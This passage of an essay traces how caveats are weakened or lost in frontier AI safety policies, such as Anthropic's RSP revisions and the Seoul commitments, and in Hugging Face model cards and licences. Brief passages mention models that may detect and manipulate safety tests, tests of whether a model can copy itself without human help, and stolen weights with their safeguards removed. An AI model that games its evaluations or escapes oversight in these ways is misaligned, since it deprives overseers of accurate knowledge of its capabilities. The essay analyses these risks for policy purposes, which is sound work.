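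Christiano had said that many people would quite likely die if a takeover happened. Wells quotes this condition in full, but it is missing from the claim in the article's subtitle that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can still have a probability well below half.

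## Company policies for dangerous AI capabilities

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it as they improve. If a model has that capability, the company must have certain safeguards ready before developing it further or releasing it.

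METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed this design on 26 September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. The proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), owes much to Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF. It includes the example of a model that could guide a terrorist through laboratory work. Before anyone used the model, including the developer's own staff, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. If the developer's security was too weak for this, it should not build more such models until its security improved.

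### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic took advice from METR and adopted the first such policy a week before METR published its proposal. Anthropic (2023) defined AI safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program, and Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

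Models improve during training, so a model can become dangerous before the company notices. Anthropic tried to prevent this with a safety buffer. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous amount.

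Suppose the warning point is 1 unit of effective compute and the danger point is 6. In the worst case, a model is just below 1 at one test and just below 4 at the next. The second test triggers the warning, and the model's effective compute could still grow by half before the model became dangerous. But this margin holds only if the tests bring out everything the model can do. If someone who stole the model could improve it as much as tripling its effective compute would, the model at 4 units would perform like one at 12, twice the danger point.

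### Four qualifications

Anthropic and METR both warned about this weakness. Anthropic wrote that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models" and did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. A model that gives no dangerous answers in testing might still give one to a different prompt. METR wrote that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

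They also presented the thresholds as provisional. Anthropic compared its work to "building the airplane while flying it" and left level 4 undefined. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic wrote that course correction "will almost certainly be necessary".

METR added the third qualification, that voluntary policies do not replace regulation, only on 26 October. In September it had called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum post that reproduces part of the September text, includes the claim that adopting such a policy should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" danger and react. After some readers worried that METR was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation, it rewrote the opening to say "we expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient to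 adequately contain risks from AI". It also weakened the other claim, so that a policy should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer was to notice danger. Anthropic wrote its policy before these changes, so it could not have copied the warning.

One reader of the forum post wanted METR to state in "giant red letters" that a company can respond only to the risks it notices. The reader also thought tests could show that a model is dangerous but could never show that it is safe.

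The fourth qualification is that development halts if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. There were exceptions from the start. Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was rushing towards an imminent catastrophe, and would consult governments first. Under METR's broader exception, a developer that had exhausted every other way of stopping dangerous rivals might sometimes continue, but it should tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe.

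### What adopters did with the warning about tests

METR worried about a "lack of fidelity in communication" about what a policy had to do. The UK government was faithful on this point in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for AI companies that it published on 27 October 2023, just before hosting a summit on AI safety. Officials wrote that no set of predefined observations was likely to detect every identified risk "sufficiently reliably", and advised companies to consider other evidence, such as expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour.

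Companies were less consistent. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The commitments included publishing a safety policy. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to that month's update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of the 12 policies include an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not.

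Some of these five companies may have had good reason to leave this out, since METR wrote its original advice mainly for frontier developers. That reason does not apply to xAI, which competes at the frontier. METR also notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most of the others, and a policy based on scores is especially vulnerable to tests that underestimate a model's capabilities.

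Anthropic kept the warning but weakened the measure based on it. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much a model might still improve, which outsiders will find harder to check than a number. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did this because the science of testing was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" Anthropic needed. But that uncertainty was a good reason to have a buffer. Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

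The 2026 policy extends the original warning to models that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In 2023, a commenter on the forum post was 95 per cent confident that deliberate deception about capabilities would not be one of the hard problems in testing the kind of models then in use.

### Provisional thresholds

Companies had little reason to drop the second qualification, because calling a threshold provisional leaves them free to change it, as well as warning readers that it may be wrong. All 12 policies in METR's comparison provide for updates.

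Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its policy. Under the 2023 version, a model that passed the tests for surviving and copying itself would have needed the stricter safeguards of level 3. From October 2024 it needed only further evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that its original threshold for these abilities was too low to justify level 3. The same revision added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for level 3, so that security measures no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

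Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such thresholds can be to draft. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It said that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

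Google DeepMind's thresholds, in the version of its policy that METR compared, are capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has stricter requirements for the form thresholds take. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic had similarly promised in 2023 to define each new level before training models at the one below, but it dropped the promise in March 2025, saying that capabilities do not naturally fall into such groups.

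A measurable threshold is easier to enforce, but it may be a poor one. If a signatory chose a test score as its threshold, the UK government's warning about predefined observations would apply to that score too.

### From voluntary policies to law

The UK government changed the third qualification more than the others. It wrote that its guide was not government policy and that companies would be "best placed to determine" which practices applied to them. That accurately describes the guide's legal status, but METR's point had been that voluntary action would not be enough.

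GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes AI companies' policies for dangerous capabilities as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer still chooses them.

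A law that requires a company to keep its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. People who read only a company's voluntary policy also may not learn all of its legal obligations. Where the requirements of laws such as SB 53 differ from Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, the company addresses them in separate documents.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

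Anthropic has not presented voluntary policies as enough. It writes in its 2026 policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside companies, together with limits on how fast AI can speed up its own development.

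### Halting when safeguards are not ready

Companies give up the most by keeping the fourth qualification. At Seoul they committed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's comparison found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Six companies had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither.

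Naver, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all signed the Seoul commitment, which covered development, but METR found no condition for halting development in the policies they then published. These are among the clearest losses in these documents. Distance from the source is a poor explanation, because the companies can hardly have been unaware of a commitment they had signed. Lack of space is also a poor explanation, because a policy document has room for one more sentence. The companies' incentives explain the omission better, though they could reply that the Seoul commitment still applies to them whether or not they repeat it.

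Stopping deployment is not an adequate substitute because, as the UK government pointed out, a dangerous model can do harm without being released, if someone steals it or something goes wrong while staff are using it. The UK guide kept both halves of the condition, but as advice. It said companies should commit in advance to proceed only with the agreed safeguards in place, and should prepare to pause.

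OpenAI's requirements depend on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. In the version of its policy that METR compared, a model reaches the "high" level if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying the model, and security controls while developing it. OpenAI requires the wider safeguards during development only if the model reaches the "critical" level, for example if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

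Someone who read only the summary of METR's comparison could miss these differences. The summary describes conditions for halting development and deployment as a feature of "the policies". METR wrote that passage in August 2024, when it was comparing three companies, and carried it over. The counts appear in a table a few pages later.

| Qualification | Kept | Changed | Missing or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
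| Tests may miss a capability | UK government; Anthropic; seven of the 12 company policies | Anthropic replaced its fixed buffer with informal estimates | Five of the 12 policies have no commitment to avoid underestimating models |
| Thresholds are provisional | UK government; all 12 company policies | The EU code requires measurable levels, with one still ahead | No clear case |
| Voluntary policies do not replace regulation | Anthropic; Amodei | The UK government left companies to decide what applied to them; SB 53 makes them follow their own frameworks | No clear case |
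| Development halts if safeguards are not ready | Seoul commitments; eight of the 12 company policies | The UK government gave it as advice; OpenAI divides it by severity | Missing from four of the 12 policies; Anthropic withdrew its general promise in 2026 |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew this general promise and replaced it with two lists. The first contains measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

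Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a good case that their models are safe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. In 2023, missing safeguards were enough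 to require a pause. Now, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay if it cannot tell what its competitors are doing, although it says it would strongly consider delaying.

Anthropic had answered part of this argument in 2023. In a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom, it wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Outside critics had also attacked similar reasoning before the 2026 revision. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued that AI companies were using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards, and were deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They wrote mainly about military uses of AI, but their objection applies here because a company that fears reckless rivals can always cite them as a reason to continue.

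The revision partly follows the exception METR proposed in 2023. If Anthropic cites competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must say so, publish its reasoning, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. METR also wanted the developer to exhaust the alternatives first, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The revision has the weaker requirement that Anthropic report what lobbying it did.

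For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with what people could do using the best models of 2023, so later releases by other companies cannot raise the threshold. OpenAI similarly uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. However, Anthropic's response after a model crosses its threshold for automated research now depends on competitors.

This was a documented revision rather than a loss. Anthropic (2026) lists earlier versions of the policy with marked-up comparisons, and version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives the safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. But other people's accounts can go out of date unnoticed. METR's December 2025 comparison, for example, covers Anthropic's old policy. Even an updated count might still include Anthropic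 among the companies with conditions for halting development, because it has kept some, but a yes-or-no entry cannot show that they are narrower.

Anthropic has since held models back without a binding promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But the pause applies only to release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants development to slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports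 that the company is preparing a further policy on the speed of development.

### The borrowed term "risk threshold"

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the AI industry took terms such as "risk threshold" from safety engineering without the conditions that gave them meaning. They trace those conditions to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that society, through its democratic institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life.

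Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for a particular part. Suppose a chemical plant would have a fatal explosion once every 10 years without a safety valve, and the public will accept one every 50,000 years. The valve must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it can fail at most 0.02 per cent of the times it is needed. That requirement falls in the third of four safety integrity levels, which covers failure rates from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent.

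The capability thresholds described above contain no such figure. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, although Anthropic was then promising to keep risk below such a level. The companies also set the thresholds themselves. The UK government had advised them to consult outsiders, including governments, but its guide was voluntary.

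It is only partly true that they borrowed the term. In 2023, METR wrote about limits on dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic wrote about capability thresholds. Anthropic took its levels from biosafety but explained where the comparison failed, since the highest biosafety levels cover existing germs, while its own higher levels were for systems nobody had yet built. A month later, the UK government used "risk thresholds" to mean limits on acceptable risk that companies would link to capabilities. At Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism applies better to these later texts than to the first two.

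A capability threshold doesn't have to serve the same purpose as Starr's limit. A company can use it to decide when to take precautions without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of many similar valves, but nobody has comparable records of pandemics caused with the help of AI.

*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the UK guidance with company policy by the policy institute IAPS, shows how the levels might be defined numerically. It tentatively suggests a risk threshold for level 3 a hundred times lower than the one for level 4. If level 4 began at a risk of one in 10,000 a year, level 3 would begin at one in a million, both before any safeguards. A company would have to tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. Publishing the numbers would at least let others object to them, but it could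 also make guesses look precise.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing about the setting in which people use a model. Engineers judge whether a system is safe for a particular job. A model could stay below every threshold in its maker's policy and still be unsafe to use for helping soldiers choose targets, because those thresholds concern a model's ability to cause catastrophes and do not measure mistakes in that job.

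### Safety cases and their assumptions

The safety case, another engineering term that AI companies have adopted, has the same condition. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that a safety case is traditionally a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The conclusion applies only to that use and environment, so an engineer has to state at least some assumptions.

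Critics fault Google DeepMind for using a safety case to set the target for how robust its safeguards must be. They argue that a safety case should show that a system meets a target already derived from a risk threshold. A developer that uses the same case to set the target and to argue that the system meets it can choose a target it already knows it can reach.

Anthropic has moved towards arguments of this kind because it found lists of required safeguards too rigid. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause particular catastrophes, but concedes that they may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Its own risk reports must describe the threats it considered, the evidence, the safeguards and any other important factors, and explain its reasoning, but assumptions are not listed separately. A reviewer could still find a missing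 assumption, but Anthropic requires a full outside review only if its Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Having to give evidence doesn't necessarily mean having to list assumptions, so much depends on what the reviewers ask for. A case for use by a few hundred supervised employees might assume that none of them is trying to make a weapon. That assumption would fail as soon as the model was released to the public, but if it was never written down, a reviewer might approve the same argument again.

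## Model cards and licences on Hugging Face

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, alter them and release the result as a new model. Whoever does this also writes the new model's documentation and chooses its licence, and so decides how many of the original developer's caveats the next user will see. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

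### How one model becomes thousands

A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents. An adapter has a similar effect but leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights, not if it just uses the same architecture or code.

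Any of these changes can make the original documentation wrong. A quantised model may do worse than its parent on the same tests, and a merged one may have the faults of several parents. Whoever makes the new model therefore has to copy the old caveats and check which of them still hold.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The model had 18 children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. A fifth-generation model is four steps away from IBM's documentation.

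### What a model card should contain

A model's caveats usually go in its model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with every model. The card should report how well the model works for different groups of people and under different conditions, such as poor lighting for a face detector. It should also list unsuitable uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples was "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A final section, "Caveats and Recommendations", was for anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the test data.

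Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, said that the program was unsuitable for judging emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged by appearance alone. It also warned that the evaluation did not cover race or skin type. The second, for a program that scores how toxic a comment is, ruled out fully automated moderation. The first version of that program had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The researchers concluded that developers should update the card with every release, which is easier for a team revising its own program than for a stranger adapting someone else's.

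Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's reliability depends on the person who writes it. They doubted that a standard format could prevent misleading cards in the near future, and also recommended outside audits.

### Cards without warnings

Hugging Face adopted the term "model card" and displays the text file that comes with each model under that heading. According to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023), Hugging Face did not check what the file contained. The study covered 132 model documents from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 32 per cent said when not to use the model, and another 45, about a third, linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues,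 2023) examined 378 Hugging Face cards from July 2022. Only one had a section for caveats and recommendations.

These low figures matter for measuring loss, because nobody can drop a caveat that the first developer never wrote.

A much larger study suggests that the situation then got worse. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found these in 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in October 2022. But 52,983 of the 2024 cards still had the template's request for information in place of the information itself. Only 9,668 cards, or 2 per cent of the total, described a risk, compared with 4,179 of 32,111 cards, or 13 per cent, in 2022.

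In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), people who build applications chose a compulsory full template on Hugging Face more often than any other measure. The blank sections are a reason to doubt that this would be enough, and so is Hugging Face's experience with datasets, for which it did enforce a template. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled 321 dataset cards and found that 10 of the template's 19 subsections were empty in at least 57 per cent of them. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this, since a heading can make an organisation appear to follow the proper procedure even if nobody has done the work.

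Documentation is more common for widely used models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a card, 75.2 per cent had what the study calls safety-specific fields, and 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The study measured safety information by searching for keywords, so a vague statement that a model "may generate harmful content" could count as much as a detailed test report.

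Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many safety and governance terms the documentation contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many such terms, while Alibaba used few for its Qwen models. Evidently, users who wanted warnings did not favour the developers who supplied them, or there were too few such users to affect download numbers.

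Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences did not mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, and including them would have raised the share with a policy from 21 to 40 per cent. Alibaba had therefore separated the restrictions from the models before anyone else copied them.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) gives more recent figures for about 98,000 models. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model and what is known about it. The field for technical limitations was filled in for 16.7 per cent of models, and the field for a safety risk assessment for 9.8 per cent. These figures may be underestimates, because some information probably never reached the structured fields. The study found no entries for intended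 use, although Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a section on it in half of the model cards they examined.

### From parent to child

To build family trees, Laufer and colleagues collected data on all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Uploaders can add a tag naming the model they started from, and each tag links a parent model to its child. The researchers then downloaded the 1.25 million available model cards and compared parents' cards with their children's.

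On average, the child's card was about 5,000 characters shorter, and the parent's was roughly twice as long. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not in those of merged or quantised ones, which suggests that the software people use for fine-tuning writes it. (This is standard text from a program, and need not involve a language model.)

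The 5,000-character figure probably reflects the difference between a few companies' showpiece models and the models people build from them more than what happens when one hobbyist adapts another's work. The average card on the whole site has only 3,576 characters, so the parents in these pairs must have had unusually long cards. A base model with a thousand children also counts a thousand times, once for each pair.

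In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, about 64 per cent of model publishers said that deadlines always or often kept them from documenting a model completely, compared with 38 per cent for technical complexity and 13 per cent for worries about competitors. Only about 7 per cent of the invited publishers took part, and few people would volunteer that they had left out a warning to make their model look better. Still, a shortage of time fits the automatic text and the blank templates. Saving time is an incentive of a sort, but it doesn't require any wish to hide the caveat. Compression explains little here, because a card can be as long as its author likes, and the longest on the site has 18 million characters.

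Distance from the base model also contributes to the loss of caveats. Only 28 per cent of the publishers and 31 per cent of the application builders surveyed had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Both groups complained that information was scattered across websites and that the creators of base models had not documented them.

### Licences that have to travel with the model

Unlike a warning on a model card, a restriction in a licence is a condition of using the model. Some AI licences also require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires distributors to give "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives a copy" of the agreement. If legal duties keep caveats attached to a practice as it spreads, the effect should be visible in models redistributed under these licences.

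McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, estimated that 12.1 per cent of licensed models on Hugging Face had a licence restricting how people may use them, and 61.5 per cent had a conventional open-source licence. The restrictive licences include those for Gemma and Meta's Llama, and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). One RAIL licence forbids using a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and the Llama and Gemma policies have similar rules. Such clauses mostly concern uses that the developer thinks are wrong, so they are a poor substitute for a statement of what the model does badly. Limitations of that kind, such as a smile detector's inability to recognise sadness, would be out of place in a licence.

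Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence stayed the same in 85 per cent of them. When it changed, it usually became more permissive. Changes from the Gemma licence, for instance, were most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two open-source licences that do not restrict what people use a model for. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued.

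If each step from one generation to the next had a 15 per cent chance of changing the licence, independently of the other steps, and no one ever restored the original, 52 per cent of fifth-generation models would still have it after four steps (0.85⁴). The true figure could be higher or lower, because some licences are much more likely to be changed than others, and some developers are much more likely to change them.

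A model released under a new licence can still be subject to older ones. According to Chae and colleagues, the distilled models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were trained on a larger model's outputs, are subject to both the MIT licence and the licences of the models they were built on. Someone who looked only at the MIT label would miss the other licences' terms. Where a developer does replace a restrictive licence with MIT, the result is worse than stating no licence, because the new text says that users may do what the old one forbade.

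The missing notice can also make the rule harder to enforce. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that users could find only by following a link, unless the users had proper notice of them. Developers of open-weight models also often cannot see how people use their models, and McDuff and colleagues found tools for detecting violations "severely lacking".

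### From model to application

Most people use models through applications and never download one, so the last step, from model to application, matters most to them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for programs that used any of about 9,000 popular models. They checked that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment, then scanned each project for licences and compared them with the model's.

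The researchers examined 362,424 links between a model and an application, and 35.5 per cent conflicted with the model's licence under their rules. Nearly all of these conflicts arose because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. In 85 per cent of them, the model had a licence written specifically for AI. Only 0.4 per cent of applications built on models with such licences kept a licence of this kind.

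The result depends heavily on the compatibility rules. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility table to the same links, the share in conflict was 3.2 per cent. They argue that the European table misses the terms of AI licences, which is a good reason to prefer their own rules. But their rules have a problem too, because, as they acknowledge, an application's own code can have a different licence as long as the model's terms come with it. A project under the MIT licence that included a copy of the Gemma agreement would be doing what Google asked. The scanner could detect several licences in one project, so it should have picked up at least some of these copies, and the 0.4 per cent figure suggests there were few.

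A more serious objection is that many applications do not include the model. Their code names it, and the user's computer downloads it from Hugging Face, which displays the licence. The developer may therefore not have distributed anything the licence covers. The user is unlikely to see the restrictions, but the 35.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than it appears.

Permissive licences also require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. In a second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people did. They use "permissive-washing" to mean labelling something as free to use while leaving out the documents that make it so. Of 4,077 models with permissive labels, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text, and 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright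 notice. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2 per cent had both.

One of the models in this audit, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, derives from MiniLM, a compact language model released by Microsoft. Another developer halved MiniLM by keeping every second layer, and the Sentence Transformers project fine-tuned the result to find sentences with similar meanings. Jewitt and colleagues traced that version to 907 applications. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but the licence text is missing from its page, so the applications' developers could not have copied it from there. They could have found the standard text elsewhere if they had known they needed it.

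The difference between the two websites is probably due to their design. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, which people copy along with everything else. On Hugging Face, the uploader fills in a line at the top of the card. Even large organisations followed this practice, and of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones, only seven met both requirements.

When a model had both the full text and a notice, Jewitt and colleagues looked for the same notice in the applications that used the model. The table shows their results alongside the others.

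| Step | What should carry over | Share that kept it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to derived model | The same licence | 85% of 320,065 | Laufer and colleagues |
| Model to application | A licence written for AI | 0.4% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
| Dataset to model | Copyright notice | 28% of 58 | Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 |
| Model to application | Copyright notice | 6% of 2,104 | Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 |

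Neither audit looked for warnings about a model's weaknesses. These might be lost even more often than copyright notices, since a notice is only one line long, rarely goes out of date, and is backed by law. But a programmer who ignores the notice as a formality may still pay attention to a warning that the model fails on long texts, because that failure would break the application.

### Shorter cards and lost caveats

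The family trees are weaker evidence than they seem that developers drop caveats as they adapt models, partly because a short card may rely on its parent's. Laufer and colleagues identified each model's parent from a recorded link, so a reader of the child's card could follow that link and find the original warnings, if there were any. A reader of a fifth-generation card would have to follow four links, and few people go beyond the first. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face name a base model, so the models most likely to have lost their caveats may be missing from the trees.

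Many derived models also have hardly any users. When Jewitt and colleagues removed every model that nobody had "liked", 148,729 of 1.92 million remained, or 8 per cent. Likes are a crude measure of use, but a student's practice upload with a blank card does little harm if no one else runs it. An average across all models is a poor guide to how many people miss a warning, because it counts that upload the same as a model used in hundreds of applications.

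A card's length also doesn't show what it contains. A company's card may be long because it includes test results, which a developer who fine-tunes the model is right to leave out because they describe the original model. A card can also repeat its parent's warnings word for word. Rao and colleagues found 9,668 cards that described risks, but only 2,672 remained after they removed duplicates, so about 7,000 repeated another card's warnings. Some of these warnings were probably copied faithfully from parent to child, and some may have been boilerplate that had little to do with the model.

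To measure lost caveats directly, researchers would have to compare the warnings themselves:

1. Choose pairs in which the parent's card states at least one real caveat, and sample them by number of downloads so that widely used models count for more.
2. List each of the parent's caveats separately, noting whether it concerns scope, uncertainty, an unsuitable use or something the user must do first.
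3. Decide whether each one still holds for the child. A warning that a model is weak in French may be obsolete once someone has fine-tuned it on French text.
4. Look for the caveat in the child's card, its licence and anything they link to, and record whether the developer kept it, weakened it, left it behind a link, withdrew it with a reason or dropped it.
5. Repeat this for later generations and for the applications at the end.

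Much of the second step could be automated. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract risks from cards, and it agreed with human readers 90 per cent of the time on a sample of 50. The later steps need more judgement. Bhat and colleagues asked raters only whether certain information was present, but after a first round of corrections to the checklist, the raters' agreement score was still just 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on the three most disputed questions rose to 0.73 after Bhat and colleagues rewrote them.

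The third step takes the most work because it requires running the child model and testing whether it still has the old weakness. We would learn more from testing a few hundred well-chosen parent-child pairs than from measuring the length of another million cards. For applications, the researchers would also have to open the program and check what it shows users, since a warning may appear on the screen but in none of the files that the two licence audits searched.

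## METR's time-horizon graph

A graph usually spreads as a picture without the text that explains it, whereas someone who copies a model card can copy its warnings too. In March 2025 METR, the non-profit that proposed the design of frontier safety policies, published a graph showing that the length of the tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the graph to Moore's law, the decades-long exponential growth in the power of computer chips. They also say it helped prompt calls for slower AI development from people such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

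METR tried harder than most developers of a method to keep its caveats from being lost. It stated the graph's limits at the start, repeated them as misreadings spread, and eventually changed the tasks the graph was based on.

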